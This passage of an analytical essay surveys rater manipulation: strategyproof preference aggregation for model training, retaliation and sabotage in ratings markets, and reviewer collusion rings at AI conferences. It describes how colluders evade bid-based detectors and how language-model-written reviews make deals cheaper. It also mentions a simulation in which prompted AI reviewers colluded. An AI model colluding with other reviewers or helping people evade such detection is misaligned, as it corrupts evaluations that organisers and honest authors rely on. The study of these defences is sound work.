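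This would be a serious problem for a developer using the same algorithm on ordinary chatbot answers. Three ratings per answer are far too few, and annotators may not have rated enough answers for the model to infer their viewpoints. It's also unclear what the main disagreement would be. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more dimensions might treat differences in tone or humour as political camps, and people who rate chatbots may disagree most about tone.

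### Training that a single rater cannot manipulate

Developers who train a model on preferences need to combine opinions about many features of an answer. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a simple case in which standard methods fail this test. Suppose one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the model learns to give B. The lie raises the first annotator's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

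No method can rule this out in general without giving up most of the benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the total benefit of the best model, which is a tenth with ten annotators. The proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that, in essence, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options. If one annotator decides, the result may be worthless to everyone else, and if the two options are fixed, both may be bad.

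The researchers get around this by assuming that training can adjust each feature without affecting the others, so that a model can become warmer without becoming longer. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate how much weight each annotator gives to each feature, using only that annotator's comparisons.
2. Take the median weight across annotators, separately for each feature.
3. Because the estimates are uncertain, choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

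Suppose three annotators give warmth weights of −0.2, 0.5 and 1. The median is 0.5, so the model learns to be warm. If the annotator who dislikes warmth claims a weight of −5, the average becomes negative and a method based on averages would train a cold model, but the median is still 0.5. Claiming to like warmth wouldn't help the annotator either, since it could only raise the median.

The guarantee is approximate because the method has to estimate the weights. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. Ordinary guarantees only need data about the best model, but this one needs comparisons that cover the whole range of models training might produce, because a lie could lead to any of them.

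Two errors reduce accuracy. The first arises because a median differs from the average that would give the greatest total benefit, and it is at most about √(d/k), however many comparisons each annotator makes. The second is estimation error, which has a bound of about k√(d/n), where the factor k comes from using a median. If the organiser doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second bound the same.

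The theorems assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they cover only people who lie alone. Two annotators can still gain by coordinating their lies. Suppose Ana gives warmth a weight of 3 and humour −2, Ben gives warmth −2 and humour 3, and Carl gives both −2. If they are honest, both medians are −2 and the model is neither warm nor funny. If Ana pretends to like humour and Ben pretends to like warmth, both medians become positive. Ana and Ben each get the feature they care about most, but Carl loses more than they gain together. One person with two accounts could shift the medians in the same way.

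### Honest minorities

The main objection to robust aggregation is that an honest minority can look just like a group of colluders. If three of five annotators don't care whether a chatbot uses plain language and two care a lot, the weights they give it might be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.4 and the median is 0, so using the median disregards the two who care. Steinhardt and colleagues' method may likewise discard honest people as an unreliable group if they consistently disagree with the organiser. Leaderboards that filter out unusual votes may also exclude honest minorities.

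Community Notes protects minorities more in one respect, because a camp's size hardly matters. A small camp can block a note that a large one supports, but either camp can also block an accurate note. DiResta, who built an AI writer to correct election rumours, concludes that consensus has limits. If one side firmly believes a false claim, a correction may never win enough support from that side to appear.

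Penalties for disagreement may also change how people rate. In September 2022, X began requiring new contributors to match final outcomes often enough in their ratings before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that the smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members' estimated viewpoints moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and political alignment fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

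Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people guess the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. That is plausible because the rule rewards conformity. But X also changed owners in October 2022, and a weaker link between politics and ratings could also mean people had become fairer.

They propose to weight raters by how stable their ratings are, after allowing for each rater's generosity and viewpoint. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence if the disagreement is predictable. Goyal and colleagues object to this kind of weighting because a partisan who ignores quality can be very predictable. A colluder who follows a fixed rule can be too. Their own weights avoid that problem by rewarding agreement with the estimated quality of notes, but this could penalise an honest rater who notices a fault that most people miss.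 They checked for political bias and found average weights of 0.98 and 1.01 for the two camps. These averages are reassuring about political bias, but they are little evidence of how the weights treat dissenters within each camp.

Predictive accuracy can't settle this dispute. Both teams report that their weights improve predictions of held-out ratings, but a method can predict ratings well even when most raters are wrong. Trusted answers on a sample of disputed items would show whether the dissenters were right. For questions of taste, such as how warm a chatbot should be, the developer instead has to choose whose preferences the model should follow, or train it to behave differently for different users.

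## Do raters trade favours? Evidence from peer grading, marketplaces and online contests

How useful these protections are depends on how often raters trade favours, which raises ratings, and how often they commit sabotage, which lowers them. Outside academic reviewing, researchers have measured both in classrooms, online marketplaces and design contests, and in laboratory games that imitate these settings.

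### A class that gave everyone top marks

De Alfaro and colleagues analysed a class of 83 students at an American university who used their tool, CrowdGrader, to grade each other's homework. There were 27 assignments, and each student graded five submissions per assignment. Part of a student's mark depended on how closely their grades matched those of other students. The early assignments were fairly easy, so many submissions deserved full marks. The share of students who gave full marks to everything they graded then grew, reaching about 60% by the thirteenth assignment. Submissions with obvious flaws got high grades, and students who graded carefully lost marks for disagreeing.

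The instructor then announced a new procedure that would penalise this. The share fell sharply at the next assignment, but the procedure was hastily designed and didn't work. The students soon went back to inflated grades, apparently because they had found this out.

This wasn't an exchange of favours in the strict sense. A student who gave full marks didn't need to know whose work it was or expect anything from that person. The student benefited because everyone else was doing the same, an uninformative equilibrium that the class reached without anyone organising it. According to de Alfaro and colleagues, a few students start it, and honest ones then notice and join in, partly to save work and to avoid the penalty for disagreement. They saw the same behaviour in more than one class, but the 60% figure comes from a single course, so it is evidence of how far inflation can go and not of how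 common it is.

An earlier version of the tool made students rank submissions, which prevented them from giving everyone the top mark. Students strongly disliked ranking, and the developers eventually dropped it. Asking annotators to choose the better of two chatbot answers also prevents them from giving both the top rating, but they can still agree to choose whichever answer comes first.

### Retaliation on eBay

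Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in an eBay trade could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. Whoever rated second could therefore respond to the first rating. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined 700,000 completed trades from seven countries.

About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of trades, but both did in 64%. Some of that gap could exist without reciprocity. For example, if half of all trades were between people who rate 90% of the time, and half between people who rate 50% of the time, both sides would rate in 53% of trades.

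The order of the ratings is better evidence. A bad trade can leave both sides unhappy, but that should make their ratings agree to much the same extent whoever goes first. In fact, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. The paper's counts of who complained, and in what order, show how large the difference was:

- If the buyer complained first and the seller then left a rating, the seller complained back more than four times out of five.
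- If the seller rated first and the buyer then complained, the seller had complained less than one time in four.

These figures count neutral and withdrawn ratings as complaints. The comparison is imperfect because sellers who expect trouble may hold back their rating. Sellers who did retaliate took a median of less than a day to respond to a negative rating, compared with three days for a positive one.

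Anger probably explains some of this, but sellers also had practical reasons. Future buyers could see the retaliation in a seller's history and might hesitate to complain. The two sides could also agree to withdraw their ratings, so a seller could use a negative rating to bargain for the removal of the buyer's. In a follow-up with laboratory markets, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found that the option to withdraw ratings, which is meant to help traders settle conflicts, made them worse.

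The main harm of retaliation may be that it deters people from complaining. In one American sample, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay trades. That estimate relies on assumptions about why people stay silent, and fear is only one possible reason. Still, an organiser who searched the ratings for retaliation would miss anyone who kept quiet to avoid it. Another study that Bolton and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring how common reciprocity is. It estimates, again with some assumptions, that traders made their feedback depend on their partner's 20% to 23% of the time.

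Reciprocity also had benefits. Sellers often gave a positive rating and asked for one in return, so buyers rated many satisfactory trades that they would otherwise have left unrated. On Amazon's German site, where only buyers' ratings are public, a small survey of sellers suggested that buyers rated about 41% of trades.

### Hiding ratings until both sides have rated

An organiser can prevent retaliation by revealing both ratings at the same time. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, started doing this in 2005. In Bolton and colleagues' data on 192,392 transactions, the correlation between the two sides' ratings averaged 0.62 before the change and 0.21 after it, while the average rating hardly moved.

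MercadoLivre, eBay's site in Brazil, also hid ratings at first, and 18.7% of buyers' ratings there were complaints, roughly ten times the share on eBay's American and German sites. But Brazilian buyers may have had more to complain about, for example because of the postal service, so hidden ratings may explain only part of the difference.

Airbnb's experiment gives firmer evidence because the company randomly assigned when hosts and guests could see each other's reviews. Some could see them as soon as they were submitted. For the rest, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had written them or a time limit had passed. In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) analysed trips that ended in May and June 2014.

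Hiding the reviews reduced the share of guests' ratings that were five stars from 74% to 73%, and raised the share of their reviews with negative text from 13% to 14%. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that one-star ratings by guests fell by 31%. That drop would be expected if some guests had been using one-star ratings to punish hosts who criticised them. Guests and hosts also reviewed more often and sooner, apparently out of curiosity about what the other had written.

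Some guests did retaliate, but reciprocity explains very little of why Airbnb's ratings are so high. If fear of revenge had been holding back many complaints, hiding the reviews should have changed the five-star share by much more than one percentage point. Fradkin and colleagues also found that the new rule didn't reduce adverse selection, in which guests keep booking poor listings because they can't tell them from good ones.

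Missing reviews seem to have mattered more. In a second experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The offer raised their review rate by 70%, and the share of five-star ratings was eight percentage points lower. The experiment covered only guests who were slow to review, but it suggests that guests who normally leave no review had worse stays.

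Ratings can also rise because raters don't want to harm the people they rate. Holtz and Fradkin describe a study of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, where 80.7% of public ratings were at least 4.75 out of 5 by 2014. Clients' private feedback, which has less effect on a freelancer's future work, didn't show the same rise. A client who inflates a rating for this reason wants nothing in return, so a ban on mutual ratings would make no difference. Annotators who review each other's work may be lenient for the same reason if they know that a colleague could lose the job because of a low score.

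### Votes returned in open contests

Contestants have more to gain from each other's votes than traders do. *Should You Really Produce What Consumers Like Online?* examined contests in which companies asked consumers for product ideas, and participants could see and vote for each other's entries. People who voted for others or sought out social ties on the site received more votes. Those votes helped them because the companies used the votes in their own evaluations. But the votes an idea received didn't significantly explain how good it later turned out to be.

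The researchers interpret this as reciprocal voting. But active voters are also more visible, so they may have received some of the extra votes because more people noticed their entries. Those votes would not measure quality either.

Popular voting also affects who competes. *Effect of Crowd Voting on Participation in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chen, Xu and Liu, 2020) examines 102 contests on Zooppa, a site where people make advertisements for companies. An expert panel awarded some prizes, and members of the site awarded others by public vote. When the share of prize money decided by vote was ten percentage points higher, a member's odds of entering were about 7% higher. This is a small absolute change, from a typical 2.8% chance of entering to about 3.0%.

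The association was weaker among people who often won the experts' prizes and stronger among people with many contacts on the site. This makes sense if contestants expect their friends to vote for them. But the study didn't observe any exchange of votes, and Chen and colleagues also suggest that less expert voters make the result more random, which encourages weaker contestants. The sponsors chose how to divide the prizes, so the contests may have differed in other ways too. If the association is causal, contests decided by vote gradually attract the people best placed to trade favours.

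### Sabotage at Threadless

The largest study of sabotage used data from Threadless, a company that prints T-shirts designed by its members. In its weekly contest, members rated each other's designs from zero to five stars over seven days. Threadless never revealed who gave which rating, and it hid each design's average rating until the rating period ended. Staff then chose the winners, usually three to six, from the highest-rated designs.

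Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, obtained the company's own records of 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to 154,086 designs in 511 contests. Designers often rated in weeks when they had no entry of their own, so the researchers could account for harsh raters by comparing the same person's ratings with and without a stake in the result. They could also account for bad designs by comparing how competitors and non-competitors rated the same design. They count extra zero-star ratings from competitors as sabotage.

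Designers rated about three quarters of their own entries and gave them five stars 97% of the time, while the average rating for other people's designs was 1.8.

Sabotage was harder to find. On average, designers were slightly kinder when they were competing, with a 0.8-point lower chance of giving zero stars. But the average hides large differences by skill, which Riedl and colleagues measured by the average score of a designer's earlier entries. In their model, competing changes the chance of a zero-star rating, in percentage points, by

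−7.1 + 1.2 × (rater's skill) + 1.9 × (target's skill)

For designers with skill scores of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, this gives approximately:

| Rater's skill | Target 1.5 | Target 2.5 | Target 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| 2.5 | −1.3 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| 3.5 | −0.1 | +1.9 | +3.8 |

Leniency and sabotage roughly cancel out when two designers of average skill, about 2.3, rate each other. Sabotage is strongest between the best designers, reaching about six points at the top of the skill range, although few designers in the data were that skilled. By these figures, most of the leniency came from weaker designers, although Riedl and colleagues emphasise that skilled designers were lenient towards people who didn't threaten them.

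A simple model of contests predicts this pattern. Suppose A and B have 40 points each, C has 20, and each person's chance of winning is their share of the total. If someone takes 10 points from B, A's chance rises from 40% to 44.4%, but C's rises only from 20% to 22.2%. Sabotage therefore helps strong contestants more, and it also helps rivals who took no part in it. Self-promotion helps weaker contestants more, since 10 extra points would raise C's chance by 7.3 percentage points and A's by 5.5.

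Skilled designers add sabotage to their self-promotion, though Riedl and colleagues describe them as shifting from self-promotion to sabotage. In the model, being a design's creator raises the chance of giving it five stars by about 87 percentage points at a skill of 1.5 and by about 76 points at a skill of 3.5. Most people who sabotaged rivals also promoted themselves.

### Two changes of rules

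Contestants might give low ratings for innocent reasons, for example because they enter when the competition looks weak. Two changes that Threadless made in 2005 help test this. In the first, the company raised the prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced the increase on the day it took effect. Over the next six months, competitors' chance of giving zero stars rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to non-competitors'. Non-competitors thought the designs had improved, so worse entries can't explain the rise.

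That is good evidence that money affects ratings. However, before the change, competitors were 3.7 points less likely than non-competitors to give zero stars, and afterwards they were still about 1.5 points less likely. For the average contestant, the bigger prize reduced leniency more than it caused sabotage.

The other change was a rule that removed a design early if its first 100 ratings averaged below 1.5 stars. Designers responded by rating their own work sooner. The typical self-rating moved from 43% of the way through a design's ratings to 25%. Designers who gave themselves five stars purely out of pride would have had no reason to hurry. Many may also have sincerely liked their own designs, and the timing doesn't show how much they exaggerated.

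Self-promotion changed the top-rated design in only 7 of the 511 contests. Nearly everyone did it, so its effects mostly cancelled out, and each design had about 250 ratings from designers anyway. Sabotage changed the top-rated design in 12% of contests and at least one of the top three in 48%. In close contests, those figures were 25% and 65%. A rise of a few percentage points in the share of zero-star ratings can therefore change the top ranks when the leaders are nearly level, as they are on many AI leaderboards.

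Sabotage also affected which designers entered the next contest. After receiving one standard deviation more sabotage than average, designers in the least skilled fifth were about 16% less likely to enter, while those in the most skilled fifth were 12% more likely. Riedl and colleagues suggest that the best designers enjoy fierce competition. If so, tolerating sabotage will gradually fill a contest with the people most inclined to commit it.

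### Laboratory contests

Field data can't show what an honest rating would have been, but laboratory experiments come closer because the researchers control the stakes and can get outside opinions. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, had 144 participants draw pictures on a computer and submit them to one of several exhibitions. Each participant anonymously scored three other people's pictures per round from 0 to 10. Pictures with high scores were displayed and earned their creators either a fixed amount or, in the competitive version, a share of a reward split among the successful creators.

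In *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation), one of the researchers reports that a considerable number of reviewers marked down pictures competing with their own for the same exhibition. Competition also reduced agreement among reviewers and made the pictures more varied and innovative. But according to ratings from 620 outsiders, it didn't improve average creativity, and it led reviewers to reject more good pictures.

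In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) gave people an even stronger reason to cheat. They put 140 participants into groups of five and asked them to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. All five then scored everyone's answers, including their own, from 0 to 10. The person with the highest total in each group won about $50, and the others got $5. Participants couldn't see the scores that others in their group gave, so the surest way to win was to give oneself 10 and everyone else 0.

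Only 8 of the 140 did so. People gave their own answers an average score of 7.14 and other people's 4.32. Part of that gap may be honest overconfidence. Still, the most creative member of a group, by a separate measure of how rare the answers were, won 38% of the time, and the least creative never won. If winners had been picked at random, each member would have won 20% of the time.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this restraint with a model in which winners feel worse the more others believe they cheated. But the experimenters identified the winner only by an ID number, so participants had little reputation to lose and may simply have disliked lying. The experimenters also told half of the groups in advance that everyone would see an objective ranking at the end. This should have made cheating more embarrassing, but the experiment was too small to show whether it helped the best player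 win.

In an experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm, people competed at stuffing and addressing envelopes. When participants counted their rivals' envelopes and judged the handwriting, they often gave too little credit, but only slightly. The expectation of sabotage did more harm, because people who thought their rivals would mark them down produced less. An organiser who looked only at the size of the false reports would underestimate the harm.

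### Names and prizes

These studies suggest that raters trade favours when they can see who rated them, and mark each other down when they compete for a limited prize. The strongest evidence on visible ratings comes from Airbnb and RentACoder, where hiding ratings weakened the link between the two sides' reviews while the rest of the site stayed much the same. The strongest evidence on prizes comes from Threadless and the art game, where higher stakes or a shared reward made people rate more harshly.

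Classrooms show a similar contrast. CrowdGrader rewarded students for agreeing, and their grades rose. In the computing course that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, cash prizes depended on rank, and students marked each other down. On eBay, sellers gained nothing from a buyer's bad reputation, and they rarely complained unprovoked. In 357 of about 460,000 trades that both sides rated, only the seller complained.

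The evidence is less clear for raters who know each other's names and also compete for a prize. The product-idea contests had both features, and participants seem to have traded votes. But they could only vote for entries, so they could hurt a rival only by withholding a vote. On a scale that runs down to zero, they could also give a rival a low score. None of these studies varied both anonymity and prizes in the same experiment.

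It is also unclear how much repeated contact matters. Repeated contact should make favours easier to return, which is consistent with the extra votes that well-connected contestants received. But eBay sellers retaliated against buyers they might never meet again, because other buyers would see the retaliation, so a public record can apparently substitute for a lasting relationship.

Reciprocity doesn't always make ratings worse. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a laboratory game in which players solved test problems and reviewed each other's solutions. Cooperation between players made the reviews more accurate. The problems had correct answers, so a reviewer could be both helpful and honest. That is harder when raters judge a matter of taste, such as which T-shirt is nicer.

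Annotators who review one another's work under their own names for months are more likely to be too lenient than too harsh. The strongest workers will probably mark each other down if the company promotes only the best few.

### What would measure how common it is

The available figures can't be combined into a single rate because they are different kinds of measure, including a share of students in one class, a correlation between traders' ratings and an average change in the chance of a zero-star rating. To estimate how common each behaviour is among raters of AI outputs, an organiser would need the ratings plus a record of who rated whom, in what order, what each rater could see at the time and who was competing with whom. Annotation companies probably have most of this already.

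The organiser would also need comparisons like the ones in these studies:

- To measure reciprocity, show a random half of the pairs each other's ratings before they give their own, and compare how closely the ratings match in the two halves.
- To measure sabotage, get ratings of the same work from people with no stake in it, and compare each rater's behaviour with and without a stake.
- To find out what silent raters think, pay a random sample of them to answer.
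- To detect a whole group that has settled on top marks, compare some of its ratings with trusted ones, because the group's own ratings will agree perfectly.

Average effects also don't show how many people are responsible. The four-point rise in zero-star ratings between the best Threadless designers could mean that 4% of them always gave zero to strong rivals, or that all of them did it to one rival in 25. An organiser could remove a few persistent saboteurs, but would have to change the prize if everyone sabotaged rivals occasionally. Telling these cases apart requires many ratings from each person, linked across contests by a consistent name or account number.

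## Can rings form among strangers and escape detection? Evidence from conference reviewing

Reviewers at computer science conferences have more to trade than eBay sellers or T-shirt designers. Organisers recruit many of them from the people who submit papers, an accepted paper can decide who gets an academic job, and reviewers bid for the papers they want to judge. There is now some evidence that strangers try to collude at these conferences, although researchers who studied the problem mostly assumed that the colluders were colleagues who already trusted each other.

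### What organisers have found

The best-known account of a ring is a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM by the computer scientist Michael Littman. The ring operated at an AI conference:

1. The members submitted papers and told each other the titles, although authors are supposed to be anonymous.
2. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid for each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts.
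3. Members who got the right papers wrote very positive reviews, and perhaps lobbied senior organisers in private.
4. Some sent threats to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Others temporarily changed their own names in the conference system, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

Littman didn't name the conference and relied on an investigation that its organisers hadn't published, so the column is evidence of how a ring works but not of how common rings are. It also mentions people "trapped into collusion by more senior researchers". A senior colleague can punish someone who backs out, which a stranger can't easily do.

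In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website that handles reviewing for the machine learning conference ICLR, exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. ICLR heard almost at once about attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found outsiders harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. The organisers restored all reviews to their state before the discussion period and assigned a new area chair (a senior reviewer who recommends a decision) to each paper. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that ICLR banned community members who had taken part and rejected their papers, but doesn't give the number of people involved. Anonymity had presumably been preventing some of these approaches, which supports hiding reviewers' names from the people they review.

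In August 2026, AAAI (2026), which runs another large AI conference, told its community that it had "reports and supporting evidence" of people arranging bids outside the conference system. It banned assignments in which two authors review each other's papers after both had bid to do so. The assignment program heavily penalises swaps that arise without bids, and the organisers audit any that remain. AAAI had already banned swaps at its 2021 conference, but that evidently hadn't ended the practice.

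In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) describe messages that reviewers post on WhatsApp, Telegram and X to find partners for collusion. The messages name a conference and usually a subject area, and they propose that each person bid on the other's paper and, if assigned it, give it a high score. Xing and Brian reproduce three of these threads, translated and paraphrased so that nobody can trace them, and report that similar posts appear before every deadline. They don't count how many offers are made or how many lead to deals. Together with AAAI's letter, the posts are good evidence that strangers try to collude, but not that they often succeed.

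### Why a single exchange should collapse

It's puzzling that anyone answers these posts. Suppose Mia and Tom have met online and have been assigned each other's papers to review. An inflated review is worth 1 to the person who gets it. The reviewer loses 0.45 by writing it, partly because other reviewers will question it and partly because the organisers might notice.

If Tom inflates his review, Mia gets 0.55 by inflating hers and 1 by reviewing honestly. If Tom reviews honestly, she gets −0.45 by inflating and 0 by reviewing honestly. Her review doesn't affect the one she receives, so she does better by 0.45 if she breaks the deal, whatever Tom does, and the same is true for him. Raising the value of a good review to 100 doesn't change this, since Mia would still be choosing between 99.55 and 100 if Tom inflated his.

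Xing and Brian show how this undermines the earlier stages too. If both expect an honest review, neither has a reason to use up a bid. There is then no point in posting the offer or in telling a stranger which paper is yours, which would give them evidence to send to the organisers. In the model, a single exchange between strangers therefore never starts.

The argument assumes that nobody keeps a promise for its own sake, which is doubtful because few people in the laboratory contests took the most profitable dishonest option. A colluder who feels bound by a deal could make even a single exchange work.

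### What repetition changes

Xing and Brian's own explanation is that the exchange isn't really a single one. Large conferences have deadlines every two or three months, authors see the reviews of their papers, and the online group can remember who failed to deliver. Suppose each colluder cooperates until the other breaks the deal, and never again after that. In the model, cooperation can then last if

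δ ≥ (dπ + c_e)/b + c_b/(ρb)

where:

- δ is the discount factor, meaning what a benefit at the next deadline is worth compared with the same benefit now, including the chance that the partnership survives until then;
- b is the value to a colluder of one inflated review of their own paper;
- d is the probability that the organisers detect an inflated review, and π is the penalty if they do, so dπ is the expected penalty;
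- c_e is the extra effort of writing an inflated review that convinces other people;
- c_b is the cost of spending a bid on the partner's paper;
- ρ is the probability that this bid gets the colluder the paper.

In each round, a colluder expects to gain ρb and lose ρ(dπ + c_e) + c_b. Someone who stops cooperating avoids this round's loss but gives up all later gains. Cooperation is worthwhile if the next round's gain, discounted by δ, is at least as large as this round's loss. Dividing both sides by ρb gives the formula.

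For example, let b = 1, dπ = 0.05, c_b = 0.02 and ρ = 0.312. If colluders write their reviews by hand and c_e is 0.40, the threshold is 0.45 + 0.02/0.312, or about 0.51. If a language model does most of the writing and c_e falls to 0.08, the threshold is 0.13 + 0.064, or about 0.19. A pair who value the next round at 0.4 of the present one could therefore keep a deal going with the language model's help but not when writing by hand. If the paper's own authors draft the review, c_e is close to zero and the threshold is about 0.11.

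Reducing the effort of reviewing matters most for loose partnerships. Xing and Brian usually set δ at 0.85, well above all three thresholds. They also simulated 20,000 people who differed in how much they valued a good review and the future. The share who could sustain collusion rose from 68% with handwritten reviews to 92% with AI-written ones. The effort levels are assumptions, though, and the 68% figure ranges from 52% to 87% depending on how much people are assumed to differ in how much they value a good review.

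The formula probably makes cooperation look too easy. It averages the burden of reviewing over rounds when the colluder gets the partner's paper and rounds when they don't. But Mia is tempted to cheat after the paper arrives, when she faces the full burden of 0.45, not the average of 0.16. Comparing that burden with the value of all future rounds, using the same numbers, gives a threshold of about 0.75 for handwritten reviews and 0.34 for AI-written ones. AI still makes deals much easier to sustain, but strangers writing by hand would need a fairly durable relationship.

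One person also has to identify their paper first, which gains them a partner if the other person is genuine but may lead to a complaint if not. Xing and Brian assume that the harm from a complaint is three times the benefit of an inflated review. Revealing the paper is then worthwhile only if at least 57% of the people who respond are genuine. They consider this low enough to explain the posts, but it requires a lot of trust in a stranger, and nobody has measured what share of respondents are genuine.

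### A cheating partner or an unlucky one

Colluders can't see each other's bids. If Tom isn't assigned Mia's paper, he may have bid on it and lost, or saved his bids for papers he wanted. Mia could end the deal after one disappointment, but she would often lose a partner who had kept his side of it. If she is very patient, Tom can take her favours for a long time without returning any.

Randomised assignment, which caps the chance of any match and somewhat lowers match quality, makes this problem worse. Suppose Mia and Tom have agreed to bid on each other's papers, and Mia wants no more than a 10% chance of dropping Tom if he has bid every time. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the most sophisticated colluders get the paper they want 67% of the time, so Mia can give up after three misses in a row. With a cap of 35% on every match, their success rate falls to 31%, and she has to wait for seven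 misses. But on the paper's figures, she has to give up within five rounds to make it unprofitable for Tom to stop bidding. She can't do both, so the partners can't police each other.

This is another argument for randomisation, which people had previously valued only for making favours less likely to succeed. Xing and Brian recommend that conferences publish the cap, because the cap works partly by making bad luck a believable excuse.

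However, the result depends on how much effort a favour takes. With the handwritten reviews in the example above, Mia would have to give up within four rounds to deter Tom. With AI-written reviews, cooperating takes Tom so little effort that she could wait up to ten rounds, so a limit of seven to ten misses would work again. At four to six deadlines a year, seven misses would take more than a year, and it's hard to imagine many strangers waiting that long. Still, the formula gives less protection against AI-written favours than the main result suggests.

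The model underestimates the colluders' difficulties in another respect. It assumes that Mia can tell whether Tom, once assigned her paper, gave it the favorable review he promised. But authors don't see their reviewers' names. If all three reviews are lukewarm, Tom can claim that none of them is his, and Mia can't disprove this without evidence from inside the conference system.

A ban on swaps is less effective. In the simulation, it reduced the success rate of plain mutual bids from 31% to 26% and hardly affected the most sophisticated colluders. The ban applies only when two partners are assigned each other's papers, and often only one partner gets the other's paper in a given round.

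### Searching the bids

Organisers could instead look for groups of reviewers who bid on each other's papers unusually often. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. They used real bids on 526 papers from AAMAS 2021, an AI conference, and a larger set of artificial bids. In each dataset, they created a ring by adding bids between randomly chosen authors, then ran several algorithms that search for dense clusters, including one that had previously caught fake followers on Twitter.

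In the AAMAS data, two of the algorithms reliably found rings of 20 or more people who bid on at least 80% of each other's papers, but smaller rings mostly escaped detection. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If an algorithm with that overlap named ten suspects, about five of them would be innocent.

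Colluders can also hide by bidding on only some of each other's papers. Honest researchers in a small field bid on each other's work too, so such a ring looks like an ordinary group of specialists. In the AAMAS data, rings that escaped every algorithm still got a member assigned to as many as 30% of their papers, and up to 54% of colluders had at least one paper reviewed by another member. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that existing tools can't detect rings from bids and authorship alone, and warn that a false accusation could ruin a career.

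Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom colluded. They tried four detectors, based on odd bids, dense groups, swaps, and poor matches between reviewer and paper. Colluders could avoid detection by adding cover bids on similar papers, or by forming a ring in which nobody bid on the paper of someone who had bid on theirs. They could also adjust their publication lists or the text of their papers to score as a good match.

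The table shows the best F1 score any detector achieved. F1 combines the share of colluders caught with the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders, and a perfect detector scores 1. The percentages in the last two columns are the limits on how many honest reviewers the organisers are willing to flag.

| Colluders' method | Chance of getting the target paper | Best F1 (5% limit) | Best F1 (10% limit) |
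|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mutual bids | 31% | 0.156 | 0.567 |
| Cover bids | 27% | 0.322 | 0.551 |
| Ring without swaps | 26% | 0.110 | 0.145 |
| Adjusted text match | 86% | 0.156 | 0.567 |
| Cover bids, ring and text match | 67% | 0.216 | 0.228 |

At the 5% limit, the best detector scored 0.322. It caught 23% of the colluders, and nearly half of the reviewers it flagged were honest. Cover bids made colluders easier to find, because bidding on more papers creates more accidental swaps. Doubling the cover bids raised the score to 0.416.

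The jump occurs at the 10% limit because about 7% of honest reviewers are in an accidental swap, so organisers who accept that many false alarms can flag everyone in a swap. Flagging swaps helps against simple pairs but not against rings. Searching for longer cycles isn't a general solution either, because 18% of honest reviewers are in some cycle of up to four people.

The test for odd bids found only 4% to 7% of the colluders who used rings, but everyone it flagged was colluding. An organiser could investigate those few before accusing anyone, and use randomisation for the rest.

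Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, obtained similar results in a much smaller simulation, with 140 AI reviewers and 100 artificial papers. Each ring had two or three reviewers with closely related expertise. One algorithm found 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 reviewers in all. Another looked only at the strongest bids and flagged about four reviewers, three of them colluders. The AI reviewers colluded because their prompts told them to, so the study isn't evidence about how willing AI judges are to collude.

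### What colluders gain and who pays

In Xing and Brian's simulation, a two-person deal raised the chance that a colluder's paper was accepted by 3.2 percentage points, from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 points in groups of four. These gains are modest because colluders often aren't assigned a partner's paper, and those who are write only one of its three reviews.

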